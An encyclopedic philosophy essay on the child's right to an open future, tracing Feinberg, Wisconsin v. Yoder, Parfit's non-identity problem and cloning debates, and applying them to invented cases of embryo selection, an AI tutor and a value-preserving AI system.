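# The right to an open future and AI that shapes the values of people not yet born

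## The question, and Feinberg's right to an open future (1972–1980)

The right to an open future is a moral right that some philosophers ascribe to children. A child cannot yet choose a religion, an occupation or a spouse, but she will one day be entitled to, and on this view nobody may close off those choices before then. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg named the right in a 1980 paper, "The Child's Right to an Open Future", thinking mainly of schooling and religion. Later writers applied it to the body and the genome. Darby (2013), in *The child’s right to an open future*, used it to argue against circumcising healthy boys. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, noted that others had appealed to it in debates about vaccines against smoking, cochlear implants for deaf children, tests for late-onset genetic disease and genetic enhancement.

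People can also affect what a child will come to want, and they can start before there is a child. They do it through the embryo they choose, the machine they build to teach her, or the institutions they leave behind. The claim to be tested is that shaping a person's dispositions before she exists, or before she can judge them, wrongs her. (A disposition is a lasting tendency to want, value, feel or act in a certain way.)

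That claim is demanding, because many things are regrettable without wronging anybody. A wrong requires a person who can complain that others took something of hers they had no right to take. She may also be perfectly content, since shaping can produce contentment. Anyone who defends the claim therefore has to explain which right the shapers violated, who held it, and how she could have held it before she existed.

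### What shaping changes, and when

Millum distinguishes four things a shaper can alter: capacities, skills, options and preferences. Capacities are the powers a person needs to exercise an adult's rights at all, above all autonomy, which here means the capacity to reason about what to do in light of one's values and to act on the result. Skills include reading, speaking a second language, playing an instrument and picking up social cues, and some are very hard to acquire after childhood. Options are the courses of action actually open to a person, which depend on her capacities and skills but also on outside circumstances such as money. Preferences include both desires and values, from tastes in food to moral ideals and religious convictions.

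An upbringing can shape a child's preferences without limiting her options. A girl whose parents take her out of school at fourteen loses skills, and with them options, while one raised to find city life repellent may keep every option but never want to live in a city. Dispositions belong mainly with preferences, but they can also affect options. A child inclined to defer to everyone, for example, may never get much practice at reasoning for herself. Much therefore depends on revisability, a person's real ability to examine a value she was given and abandon it.

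Timing also matters, because it determines whether the person affected exists when the act occurs. Parents and teachers shape a child who already exists. People who select or alter an embryo act on something that may become a child. Others act before conception by setting the conditions that future people will face, and a law or an institution can carry the effect through several generations.

Three invented cases cover most of this ground.

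In the temperament case, a couple undergoing fertility treatment want an easygoing child. They can choose the embryo, out of eight, whose genes predict the mildest temperament, or edit a single embryo's genes for the same purpose. Suppose either method works, and their daughter grows up to be someone who is slow to anger and agrees easily. She is as free as anyone else to choose any career or set of beliefs.

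In the tutor case, a company sets the values of an AI tutor, a system that teaches a child over time and adapts to her. In 2026, the company decides which conduct the tutor will encourage and which moral questions it will treat as settled. A girl conceived in 2028 starts lessons with the tutor at five and keeps it until she is grown. She is alive when the tutor teaches her, but the company chose the tutor's values two years before she was conceived.

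In the preservation case, a society proud of its values builds a system to preserve them. The system drafts the school curriculum, advises the courts and steers public discussion back towards what the founders believed. It is still running in 2126. Nobody alive then had any say in building it, and most people have never heard a serious argument against the values it preserves.

In these cases, AI changes what a child will want without maiming her or forbidding her a career. The philosophers who first argued about open futures mostly had other kinds of cases in mind.

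### Two years of high school

Feinberg's argument grew out of *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case about whether Amish parents could keep their children out of ninth and tenth grade. The defendants were three fathers from Green County, Wisconsin: Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller of the Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy of the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. State law required parents to keep children in school until age sixteen. The three stopped sending theirs after eighth grade, when Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. Before the trial, their lawyer suggested copying an arrangement from Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise did farm and household work supervised by their parents. The state superintendent refused, saying this was not "substantially equivalent" to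 the education in the area's schools. The county court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each.

The Amish accepted reading and arithmetic, which a farmer and a Bible reader both need, but they objected to high school's effect on a person's values. They thought it encouraged competitiveness and a taste for worldly success in the very years when young people should be learning to enjoy manual work and preparing for adult baptism. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society who testified at the trial, predicted that it would harm the children psychologically and eventually destroy the Amish church community. Both sides assumed that two years of schooling could change who these teenagers would become.

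Wisconsin's supreme court threw out the convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result on 15 May 1972. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices; two took no part, and William O. Douglas dissented in part. Burger held that only a state interest of the highest order can outweigh a genuine claim to the free exercise of religion. He found that Wisconsin had not shown that one or two more years of school would do much for children who went on learning practical work at home, in a community that supported itself and kept the law.

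The state did argue for something close to a right to an open future. It said that some of these children would leave the Amish and would then be poorly equipped for life outside. Burger called this highly speculative and found no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. This reply was weak. Justice Byron White, who voted with him, cited Hostetler's testimony as evidence that many young people do leave. Douglas cited a 30 percent defection rate that Hostetler had observed in one Pennsylvania church, and reports of rates up to 50 percent elsewhere. Burger's other reply was better. If the state forced the children to stay in school, he wrote, it would "in large measure influence, if not determine," their religious future, so neither choice was neutral.

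White thought the question was close. He said the case would have been very different if the parents had refused all schooling. He accepted that a state may try to prepare children for a way of life they might later choose, or at least give them an alternative to the one they grew up in. Some, he noted, might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. But the children had already had eight years of school, and he could not say the state had shown that they would be unable to pick up academic skills later.

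As to whose right was at stake, Burger decided the case on the parents' religious freedom alone. They were the ones facing punishment, and the children were not parties. He expressly left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school and her parents refused. (In Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, the Court figures as having ruled that Barbara Miller had no right to a hearing about her education. Burger reserved that question.)

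Douglas thought the Court should decide the question. He argued that exempting the parents imposes their idea of religious duty on their children, and that a court has to ask for a child's views if she is old enough to disagree. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religion was the only reason she had left school, so Douglas joined the judgment in favour of her father. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy, so he would have sent their fathers' cases back for new hearings. He thought this was practical because a 1968 survey had counted only 256 school-age Amish children in the state. He wrote that the decision endangered "the future of the student, not the future of the parents", and that a child who might have wanted to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer could find her whole life "stunted and deformed".

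Asking the child is a sensible remedy when the danger is to her options. If Barbara Miller wanted to go to high school, a judge could easily find that out. Asking works less well when the danger is to her preferences. Frieda Yoder's answer was no doubt sincere, but it was also what anyone would expect after fifteen years of an Amish upbringing, and it did not show whether that upbringing had left her able to judge it. The problem is worse in the tutor case because the company made its choices before there was a pupil to ask.

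### Rights held in trust

Feinberg's 1980 paper developed Douglas's worry into a theory. He first sorted rights by who holds them. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted or killed, which he called A-C rights. A rights, such as the rights to vote, drink and freely exercise one's religion, belong only to autonomous adults. C rights belong chiefly to children. Some of these are dependency rights to food, shelter and protection, which children have because they cannot provide for themselves. Feinberg called the rest rights-in-trust.

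A right-in-trust is an adult autonomy right that others must preserve for a child until she can exercise it, and that they can violate before then. Feinberg's example is a two-month-old infant, who cannot yet walk and so cannot be stopped from walking down a public sidewalk. Someone who cut off the infant's legs would still immediately violate the right to walk there, because the act, in words of Feinberg's that Millum quotes, "guarantees now" that "certain key options will already be closed" to the adult. Freedom of religion is also a right-in-trust. As Millum reconstructs the method, Feinberg goes through the autonomy rights of adults and assigns each one a childhood counterpart, and "the right to an open future" is the collective name for these counterparts.

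Feinberg thought that protecting the freedom of the adult a child will become often means overruling the child. Darby gives everyday examples, such as parents making a child eat vegetables and go to the dentist, or refusing him a tattoo or a vasectomy. Darby adds that being allowed to stop a child from doing something irreversible to himself does not entitle parents to do it to him. When parents are the threat, Feinberg looked to the state to protect the child, since Western courts have long treated it as a guardian of last resort for people who cannot look after their own interests.

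Feinberg wavered on how much has to stay open. In places he wrote that children should reach maturity "with as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". Elsewhere, as in the passage about the infant, he spoke only of certain key options. The gap between those standards shows in his discussion of *Yoder*. He wrote that an education fit for only one way of life permanently closes off the others, so the pupil may become a pious Amish farmer, but hardly an engineer, a physician or a lawyer. He faulted Burger for showing little sensitivity to the Amish child's interest in choosing a vocation, and rejected Burger's picture of the state and the parents competing to determine the child's religion. *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014) explains that, in Feinberg's view, a state that steps in should do so to give the child the best chance of deciding for herself.

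Feinberg still held that the Court had not been mistaken. He sided with White, because the difference between eight and ten years of school was minor for the child and possibly crucial for the survival of the sect. Bandman finds this baffling in an author who wanted to maximise children's opportunities, and points out that a pupil who drops out before ninth grade may never get to college. That objection is fair if children are owed as many options as possible, but weaker if they are owed only key options, since which options are key is a matter of judgement. Feinberg was prepared to weigh a community's survival against the openness of a child's future, and the founders in the preservation case would surely appeal to their own community's survival. But a dissatisfied member of the Amish could join the larger society around them, while the people of 2126 may have no comparable alternative.

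### The circle of self-determination

Feinberg offered two grounds for keeping such rights for a child, and thought that either or both might be enough. The first is self-determination. The emerging adult is sovereign over her own life, and others must respect that sovereignty. Feinberg called this "autonomy", a word he used for both the capacity to govern oneself and the right to do so, though here he meant the right. The second is self-fulfilment, the child's well-being over her whole life, which he understood as the fulfilment of her own interests and propensities.

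He then raised a difficulty for both self-determination and self-fulfilment, in passages that Murdoch quotes at length. If a grown woman is to determine her own life, she must already have a self that does the determining. She cannot have made that self unaided, because she would have needed an earlier self to make it, and so on. At some point, heredity and other people must have formed her. Self-fulfilment has the same problem. Parents are supposed to promote their daughter's good by developing her interests, but her good depends partly on which interests they choose to develop, so they have no independent measure of it to guide them.

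This second circle bears directly on the claim about dispositions. The couple in the temperament case will say that their daughter is thriving. By her own standards she is, since she is mild and her life suits a mild person, but her parents chose those standards when they chose the embryo.

Feinberg denied that the process is fully circular, arguing that both versions of the puzzle rest on exaggerations. A child's character is never wholly unformed, and she does not need a finished one before she can help shape it. Heredity and her earliest surroundings incline her in some direction before anyone has thought about her education. From then on, her parents should respect that inclination, and she has a part in the process that starts small and grows every year, as each slightly more formed self helps to make the next. The adult is the product of both outside influences and her own accumulated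 contributions, so self-determination on this account is a matter of degree.

Feinberg thought the state should ideally let every influence work equally on the child, or at least "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences", without itself pushing her towards any of them.

It would be easy to read this as a demand that parents keep their convictions to themselves, but Feinberg asked for nothing of the kind. Parents, he wrote, are allowed and even expected to make every reasonable effort to pass on their own values "by example and precept", and their intimacy with the child gives them a privileged position from which to do it. Murdoch reconciles the two passages by saying that family, culture and religion may influence a child as much as they like, provided she remains free on reaching adulthood to choose her own idea of a good life. On that reading a religious education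 is quite compatible with an open future. What would breach the right is an upbringing after which she could no longer choose. (Millum goes further and argues that a right derived from adult autonomy has no bearing on the shaping of preferences, since adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone.)

Feinberg's answer is reasonable for ordinary families because nobody chose the child's natural bent and the influences on her come from many sources that do not act together. The second condition holds less well for the Amish, and both hold less well in the invented cases. In the temperament case, the parents chose their daughter's natural bent, so when they follow it they are following their own earlier decision. The tutor's pupil still has parents, friends and books, but one company has set the values of the teacher she spends the most time with, and possibly those of her friends'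 teachers too. In the preservation case, people may not get a real assortment of influences, because the system arranges which ones reach them at all.

Feinberg's defenders can reply to the first of these that an ordinary child did not choose her temperament either, and that the mild daughter, once born, shapes herself as much as anyone does. Her parents have not wronged her if the wrong in closing a child's future is preventing her from shaping herself later. But if the wrong is choosing her starting point for her, her later freedom does not undo it. Feinberg did not say which he meant, and he had little reason to, since nobody chose the child's starting point in his cases.

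### Whether the unborn can have a trust

Feinberg acknowledged that a right-in-trust protects the autonomy of the future adult who must make the choice, and that this adult "does not exist yet, and perhaps he never will". The idea still worked because the living child is potentially that adult, which gives the trustees someone to act for. In 2026 the tutor's pupil has not even been conceived, and Feinberg's paper on children does not settle whether anyone can hold a right in trust for her.

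Feinberg had come near the question six years earlier. *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (Feinberg 1974) argued that it makes sense to speak of rights that unborn generations have against us, and he had in mind people living five hundred years on. He started with animals. To have a right is to have a claim to something and against someone. Neither a dog nor a baby can press a claim, but the law lets trustees and attorneys press claims for babies. Some of these representatives rely wholly on their own judgement, so the one they represent need not understand the proceedings. But a representative must have an interest to represent. A custodian may look after the Taj Mahal, but not for the building's own sake, because a building has no wishes, drives or natural tendencies, and nothing can be good or bad for it. Feinberg concluded that the beings who can have rights are those who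 have, or can have, interests.

The words "can have" allow for people of the future. Feinberg's example was the natural environment, where the principle is easy to apply because anyone alive in 2126 will want breathable air. It is harder to apply to dispositions. On Feinberg's account, interests are built out of wishes, drives and tendencies, which are what the parents, the company and the founders have been setting. A trustee for the person of 2126 would therefore have to defend interests whose content depends on the act the trustee is supposed to judge. This is the same circularity as before, except that a person not yet born has no early bent for the trustee to follow.

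The result also depends on what a right is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* (2002) sets out two rival theories. On the interest theory, a right protects an interest important enough to put others under a duty, so a person who will have interests looks like a possible holder. On the will theory, a right is a protected choice, which lets its holder enforce someone else's duty or waive it. Babies can do neither, so the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known defender, allowed representatives to choose on a child's behalf, usually understood as choosing what she would choose if she could. The entry raises several difficulties with this, including that it is hard to know what someone who has never made a choice would choose. If a person's temperament is still to be decided, the question may have no single answer, because a mild woman would probably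 say she would have wanted to be mild and a fierce one would probably say she wouldn't.

Some philosophers doubt that holding rights in trust makes sense even for living children. The blog post *Are There Any Rights-in-Trust for Children?* (2014) objects that it amounts to ascribing autonomy rights to the non-autonomous, which at the least needs a careful account of why it is not a contradiction. A trustee who holds money knows what keeping it safe involves, but almost anything anybody does changes what a person could later do with her freedom of religion, so it is unclear when a trustee has preserved that right and when he has used it up. The post suggests relying instead on dependency rights and the rights that children share with adults. Those may be enough for Barbara Miller, who can claim an education now, but they offer less to someone not yet conceived, who has no needs in 2026 and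 depends on nobody.

Still, an act can harm someone who comes into existence only later. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* discusses an example that Feinberg published in 1984, in which a motorist drives negligently and, some months later, a child is born impaired who would otherwise have been born healthy. The driving made her worse off. The tutor case could have the same form. If the girl of 2028 would have been conceived anyway, she would have been the same girl with different dispositions had the tutor had different values, and we can at least ask which dispositions would have been better for her. Editing a single embryo may allow the same comparison, but picking one embryo out of eight does not. If the couple had wanted a bolder child, they would have implanted another embryo and had a different daughter, and the mild one would never have lived. Similarly, without a century of the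 founders' system, the people alive in 2126 would probably have been different people. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. An act that decides who will exist seems unable to make those people worse off, provided their lives are worth living.

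## The non-identity problem, or acts that decide who will exist (1976–1999)

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised this problem in a 1976 paper, and his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made it famous. A shorter version, in Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), begins with a straightforward case. A lazy technician doesn't check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Like Feinberg's negligent motorist, the technician has harmed people who did not exist when he acted. If he had done his job, the same people would have been born, and the leak would not have harmed them.

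Suppose next that a whole community must decide whether to use up certain natural resources or conserve them. If it chooses Depletion, people will live slightly better for two hundred years. After that, life may be much worse, though still well worth living. This looks like the technician's negligence on a larger scale. Parfit argued that it is different, and the argument rests on four premises:

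1. A person depends on the particular egg and sperm she came from.
2. Many acts change when people conceive, and therefore who is born.
3. An act is bad for someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. A life worth living is not worse for the person who has it than never existing.

Some philosophers reject the idea behind the opening premise and think a person could have come from different cells. On their view, if another ancient Greek couple had had a son who wrote the *Republic*, that son might have been Plato. Parfit pointed out that even they agree that if your mother had conceived a few months later, she would in fact have had a different child. He mentioned that the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asked how many of us could claim that we would have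 been born if nobody had invented the railways.

A policy like Depletion changes people's lives in many small ways, including when they have children and with whom. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have been born under both policies. Depletion therefore doesn't make the people who live with the shortages worse off, since they would never have lived under conservation, and so it is bad for none of them.

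Combined with the idea that, in Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone", this implies that the community does nothing wrong to the future. Melinda Roberts calls that idea the person-affecting intuition in *The Nonidentity Problem*, her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Most people find it attractive until they see what it permits.

The distinction underneath all this is between two effects an act can have. An act is person-affecting if it makes a particular person better or worse off than she would otherwise have been. It is identity-affecting if it changes which person comes to exist. The technician's neglect is person-affecting, whereas Depletion is identity-affecting for everyone born late enough. (It is also person-affecting for the people already alive, who gain from it.)

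### Two daughters

The same structure appears when parents choose a child's disposition. Suppose we score lives by how well they go overall for the people living them, with zero for a life no better or worse than none. A couple have two embryos and will implant one. One would become Ruth, who makes up her own mind and whose life scores 80. The other would become Clara, who is servile and whose life scores 60. Clara does what the people around her want, seldom asks what she wants herself, and is contented. The couple like the idea of an obliging daughter and implant Clara's embryo.

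When Clara grows up and finds out about her parents' choice, it is hard to say what she could complain of. She can't claim that they took 20 points of well-being from her, because she was never going to have 80. If they had chosen the other embryo, Ruth would have had 80 and Clara would never have existed, so neither woman lost the 20 points.

Now suppose the couple implant Ruth's embryo instead and, soon after she is born, give her a drug that makes her exactly as servile as Clara would have been. Her life is now worth 60 instead of 80. Her parents have made her worse off, and she has a complaint even if she is too contented to make it. So if Clara has no complaint, that is because she could never have had a better life, not because she would have been contented.

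The numbers depend on the assumption that independence makes a life go better by some standard other than satisfaction. If satisfaction were all that counted, a servile woman might easily score 80 and an independent one 60, so even the drugged Ruth would have lost nothing. Feinberg worried about this circle, and the assumption avoids it without argument.

We could restore Clara's complaint by denying that she and Ruth are different people in the relevant sense. Clark Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that the criteria for being the same person across different possible histories are too vague to support such fine judgements, and that the same child could have been born genetically impaired or healthy. If so, perhaps Clara could have been independent. But the couple might have implanted both embryos and had two daughters, who would obviously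 have been different women. It is hard to believe that Clara and Ruth are one possible person just because only one of them will be born.

Parfit had a pair of cases much like Ruth and Clara, in which a government has money for only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that gives the child a handicap, and treat it. The second would test women who want to become pregnant for an untreatable condition that has the same effect but disappears within two months, and would warn those who have it to wait. Each programme would mean a thousand fewer handicapped children a year. If the government cancels the first, a thousand people a year will be able to say that they would have been healthy but for its decision. Nobody will be able to say this if it cancels the second, because their mothers would have had different children by waiting. Parfit nevertheless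 thought the two programmes equally worthwhile.

Many readers agree with Parfit about the programmes and still feel that drugging Ruth is worse than choosing Clara. These reactions may be compatible, because Parfit limited his claim in a note to general duties to benefit people and not to harm them. He excluded special relations such as promising, friendship and political representation, which hold only between particular people. A parent's duty as trustee for her child's future choices looks more like one of these, and Ruth's parents betrayed that duty to a daughter they already had.

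### A child made to order

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka came closer than Parfit to the case of creating someone for a purpose. In Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), a wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave, and they sign a binding contract. *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), a blog post, retells the case with a couple who want the money for a yacht and a master who is reasonably enlightened. The child grows up with a life worth living, as he would insist, and doesn't wish he had never been born. If his parents had refused the money, they would have had no child, or almost certainly a different one conceived at another moment. So it seems that they have done nothing bad for him, and that the act Kavka called outrageous is morally acceptable.

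Hardly anyone can accept that, but people disagree about where the reasoning fails. Roberts thinks it misuses probability. Before the couple acted, the chance that this particular child would exist was tiny whether or not they signed, because nobody could have predicted which sperm would reach which egg. If the chance was one in a billion either way, and his life would be worth 30 as a slave and 70 as a free man, then refusing the contract was better for him, judged in advance, because it offered the same chance of a much better life. One objection is that this couple would never have had a child without the money. Roberts answers that they could have, and that this is what matters.

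That reply works for Kavka's slave, whose slavery comes from a contract rather than his genes. It is much weaker for Clara, because her parents already had her embryo, so her existence was close to certain on one choice and impossible on the other. Roberts is less troubled by cases where the person could not exist without the genetic condition, because she is less sure that such choices are wrong at all.

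Kavka suggested that the couple wrong the child by creating him merely as a means. Others have since developed this idea into an account of exploitation, on which people can exploit someone unfairly without leaving him worse off. The account fits parents who choose Clara because they want an unpaid housekeeper, but not parents who choose her because they sincerely believe that obliging people have happier lives. Clara would have a complaint against the first parents but not the second, even though she would be the same woman with the same genes. The wrong would lie in the first parents' motive, and her servility would be part of the evidence against them.

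### Blame without a victim

Parfit responded by giving up the assumption that an act must have a victim to be wrong. In the 1983 paper he proposed that, where the same number of people will live either way, one outcome is worse than another if the people in it have worse lives than the people in the other would have had. This principle is impersonal because the two groups can be made up of different people. Parfit (2017) later argued against the assumption with an extreme case: if an act that is worse for no one cannot be wrong, then it would not be wrong for all of us to choose to have no children and so end human history.

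Under this principle, Clara's parents were wrong to choose her, since she has 60 and Ruth would have had 80. But Clara has no complaint of her own under it, because the regrettable fact is that her parents had her instead of Ruth, and she is unlikely to object to that.

Parfit's example of two fourteen-year-old girls suggests that this may be the correct result. Both girls have babies now and give them equally poor starts in life. The first could have waited some years and given a different child a better start, but the second has an illness that will soon make her sterile, so she could not have had a child later. Parfit thought we can criticise the first girl, while the second seems to have done nothing wrong. Since the babies are in the same position, any moral difference between their mothers' choices must lie in the alternatives each mother had. Likewise, few would blame a couple for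 implanting Clara's embryo if it were the only one they had, even though Clara's life would be exactly the same.

Another problem with the impersonal principle is that it gives no weight to servility as such. In a society that treats deferential people kindly and makes life hard for everybody else, Clara might have 80 and Ruth 60, and the principle would then favour creating Clara. A believer in the right to an open future presumably wants to object to making a servile child even when she will be the happier one.

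Parfit's restricted principle also does not cover choices that change how many people will exist. If we add up well-being, a hundred Claras (6,000 points) are better than fifty Ruths (4,000). By the same arithmetic, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller flourishing one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Taking the average instead avoids this, but it makes it wrong to have a very happy child if the people already alive are even happier.

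### Rights that need no loss

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can wrong a person without leaving that person worse off. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline seat because of his race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. Woodward thought that rights protect particular things, so whether others have respected someone's rights doesn't depend simply on how that person's life goes overall. By the same reasoning, Kavka's couple violate their son's right not to be a slave, even though he could not have had a better life.

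This is the most promising reply for Clara, because Feinberg had already described the right she needs. In *Wrongful Life* (2004), Archard argues that creating a child can violate such a right. I violate a child's right to something if I deny her the enjoyment of it, or if I knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it. If I bring a child into existence knowing that she will be unable to enjoy it, I put her in such a situation and so violate her right.

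Whether this covers Clara depends on how servile she is. If she can notice her habit of giving way and, with some effort, drop it, then she has all her adult rights and tends to use them meekly, and no right is violated. But if she cannot form a wish of her own once someone else has expressed one, she cannot exercise her right to choose a religion or a husband, and the argument applies. The complaint is based on the loss of revisability, so it would be the same if her life were worth 90.

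Woodward's example doesn't quite match Clara's case, because the agent could have sold Smith the ticket, while nobody could have given Clara an open future if her genes rule one out. It is also odd to speak of putting her in a situation she was never outside. Parfit's related objection was that if respecting a right would do nothing for its holder, and she doesn't regret what happened, we may treat her as having waived it, much as we assume an unconscious patient would agree to urgent heart surgery. The philosopher David Velleman replied that a child does not waive a right by being glad to be born.

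Clara makes Velleman's reply more persuasive, since a servile woman will waive almost any right if somebody seems to want her to. Her agreement is worthless as evidence because her servility produces it. Parfit's defenders can appeal instead to her interests, which do seem to favour a life at 60 over none. The two sides then disagree about what rights are for, and so about whether a trustee may trade away someone's power to decide for herself in return for her existence.

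Parfit also wrote that when future people will suffer from a policy, we do not infringe their autonomy, because we cannot now consult them. Feinberg could not have accepted that as a general rule. On his theory, the right is held in trust because its holder cannot be asked. In his example, cutting off a two-month-old infant's legs is a violation even though nobody can consult the infant.

The rights view has trouble with parents who have no better option. Imagine an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose child is sure to be born a slave. If creating a child who will be denied a certain right violates that right, these parents violate it too. Yet most people would blame the slaveholders, not the parents. The couple whose only embryo is Clara's face the same problem. A defender can say that these parents infringe a right but have a good excuse. The complaint is then weaker than it looked,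 and its strength depends on the alternatives after all.

### Feinberg against himself

Feinberg did not use his right to an open future in this way. His 1986 paper *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* discusses "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which a child with a serious inherited disorder sues doctors who failed to warn her parents or offer the right test. Competent doctors could not have cured her, but they would have enabled her parents to have a different child. Feinberg noted that a remarkable number of judges had complained that the issues were too abstruse for a court and belonged to philosophers and theologians. Most courts have rejected the claims.

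On Feinberg's own comparative account, an act harms someone when it leaves her interests worse off than they would otherwise have been. A child born impaired can then complain of her birth only if never existing would have been preferable, and Steinbock and McClamrock concluded in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* that this is rarely the case. Feinberg allowed that parents may act wrongly if they knowingly have an impaired child when they could have waited and had a healthy one. He thought such an act is wrong because it brings an avoidable evil into the world, though it doesn't violate the child's rights. This view is close to Parfit's, and if it is applied to dispositions, Clara has no complaint.

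This is not necessarily a contradiction, because in 1980 Feinberg was writing about options that a particular child would otherwise have had. The infant who loses her legs would otherwise have kept them, and the Amish teenager could have gone to high school. Together, the two papers imply that Ruth should be protected from the drug and that Clara's parents are free to choose her.

The combination has the strange consequence that parents who want a servile daughter wrong her if they alter her after she comes into existence, but wrong nobody if they select her beforehand. They can avoid the complaint by acting earlier and more thoroughly. Philosophers still dispute whether gene editing alters a child or selects a different one. Someone who finds non-identity convincing will say the consequence follows from there being two possible daughters. Anyone who thinks the right to an open future is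 meant to stop parents from settling a child's character will suspect that Feinberg conceded too much. Steinbock and McClamrock instead propose the principle of parental responsibility, that people should not have children unless they can meet certain minimal conditions, but Clara probably meets those conditions at 60.

### Harm without comparison

In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued against the comparative account of harm. Suppose someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. You may be better off overall, but the bar has still injured you. Shiffrin concluded that harm is a condition that is bad in itself, not merely a loss on balance. She also thought that preventing a greater harm can justify injuring someone who cannot consent, while giving her a pure benefit cannot. This justifies Parfit's surgeon, who scars an unconscious patient to save her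 sight, but not the donor of the gold bar. Parents also need some further justification, because a child who never existed would not have suffered from it, so creating her doesn't prevent a greater harm.

This would give Clara a complaint despite her 60 points, provided that servility is a harm. But Shiffrin explained harm largely as a rift between a person's will and her life or circumstances. Kavka's slave lives with such a rift every day. Clara's case is unusual because her parents selected a will that fits the life they had in mind for her, so she has no such rift. One can extend the idea of harm to include lacking a will of one's own, but then her complaint depends on that extension, and the reason for extending it comes from the value of autonomy.

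Related theories have the same gap. Elizabeth Harman proposed that an act harms someone if it causes a state such as pain, disease, deformity, disability or death, and her list doesn't include contented deference. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) solves the problem by holding that suffering in a future life gives us a reason not to create that life. If Clara would suffer less than the restless Ruth, this reason favours choosing Clara.

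Shiffrin's view also has an unwelcome implication for ordinary cases. Every life includes some pain and ends in death, so all parents impose serious burdens on children who never agreed to them. Shiffrin accepted that having children is more morally doubtful than people suppose. Clara's complaint would then be a more serious version of the complaint everyone has against their parents, which may be less than defenders of an open future hoped for.

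### How much weight the problem carries

The non-identity problem has influenced bioethics. *Harms to “Others” and the Selection Against Disability View* (Williams, 2017) reports a general opinion that, because of non-identity, harm to the child cannot be the basis for a duty to avoid having a disabled child, except in the most severe cases. Parfit worried about such effects. He wrote that he would be tempted to suppress the argument if someone thought that Depletion mattered less because it was worse for no one.

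Some theorists have since accepted the conclusion that was supposed to be unacceptable. David Boonin argues that we condemn choices like Depletion because we confuse them with ordinary cases, in which a low level of well-being means that someone has lost something. This plausibly explains how people react to Clara. They picture a girl whose parents have broken her spirit, which is what happened to Ruth. Roberts replies that philosophers have clearly understood the distinction for decades and still think Depletion is wrong.

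In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley cites this growing willingness to accept the conclusion as one of two developments that cast doubt on the problem's significance. The other is that philosophers have developed "wide" person-affecting views, which allow us to create nobody but require that, if we create one of two possible people, we create the better-off one. On a wide view, the couple may remain childless, but if they have a daughter, it must be Ruth. "Narrow" views permit them to have either child.

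Thornley thinks both kinds still fail, and gives a harder case for the narrow ones. You can create Amy with a life worth 1, Bobby with a life worth 100, or both of them with lives worth 10. If you may create Amy alone, you may leave her at 1 when you could have given her 10 and the only other effect would have been to create someone else with a good life. If you may create both, you may cut Bobby from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. If you must create Bobby alone, then adding a third option that it would be wrong to choose makes it wrong to create Amy at 1, which narrow views permit when she and Bobby are the only choices. Wide views avoid this problem but have trouble when choices come one after another. On these views, whether an act is wrong can depend on whether the couple could have had a happier child many years before, or on whether someone carries out the same plan by pulling one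 lever or two.

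## Cloning, designed children and the argument from autonomy (1997–2007)

In February 1997 the biologist Ian Wilmut and his colleagues announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They transferred the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, a procedure that succeeded once in 277 attempts. Within days President Clinton banned federal funding for cloning human beings and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to examine the ethical and legal questions.

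The right to an open future had mostly been used to argue about what adults do to children they already have. Cloning would let parents choose a child's whole genome in advance because they liked how someone else with that genome had turned out. The argument therefore moved from schooling to embryos, where nobody can ask the child what she wants and the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that she has lost anything.

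### A delayed twin

The philosopher Hans Jonas had objected to human cloning in 1974, long before it looked possible. Identical twins normally start life together, so neither knows how the other's life will turn out. A cloned child would be the twin of someone older, and she would know, or think she knew, how a life with her genes turns out. Jonas said that cloning would violate her right to ignorance. He thought this knowledge would rob her of the spontaneity with which other people become who they are.

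In *Cloning Human Beings*, the philosopher Dan Brock, whom the commission had asked for a paper, discussed Jonas's right together with Feinberg's, though he noted that Feinberg had never applied his to cloning. Brock concluded that cloning would violate neither right. Genes do not determine what a person does with her life, so the later twin's future would be open even if she believed otherwise. He compared her to a man who sees a car just like his own go past, wrongly assumes that his has been stolen, and gives up his plans for the day. The man misses an outing, but the driver has not violated his property rights. Cloning might likewise cause the twin serious distress without taking away her open future, though Brock thought such distress would be a strong reason against cloning if experience showed that it was typical.

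*Ethical Considerations*, a chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's 1997 report, came close to the same view. According to the chapter, Feinberg's argument does not apply if someone can show that the twin's belief is false.

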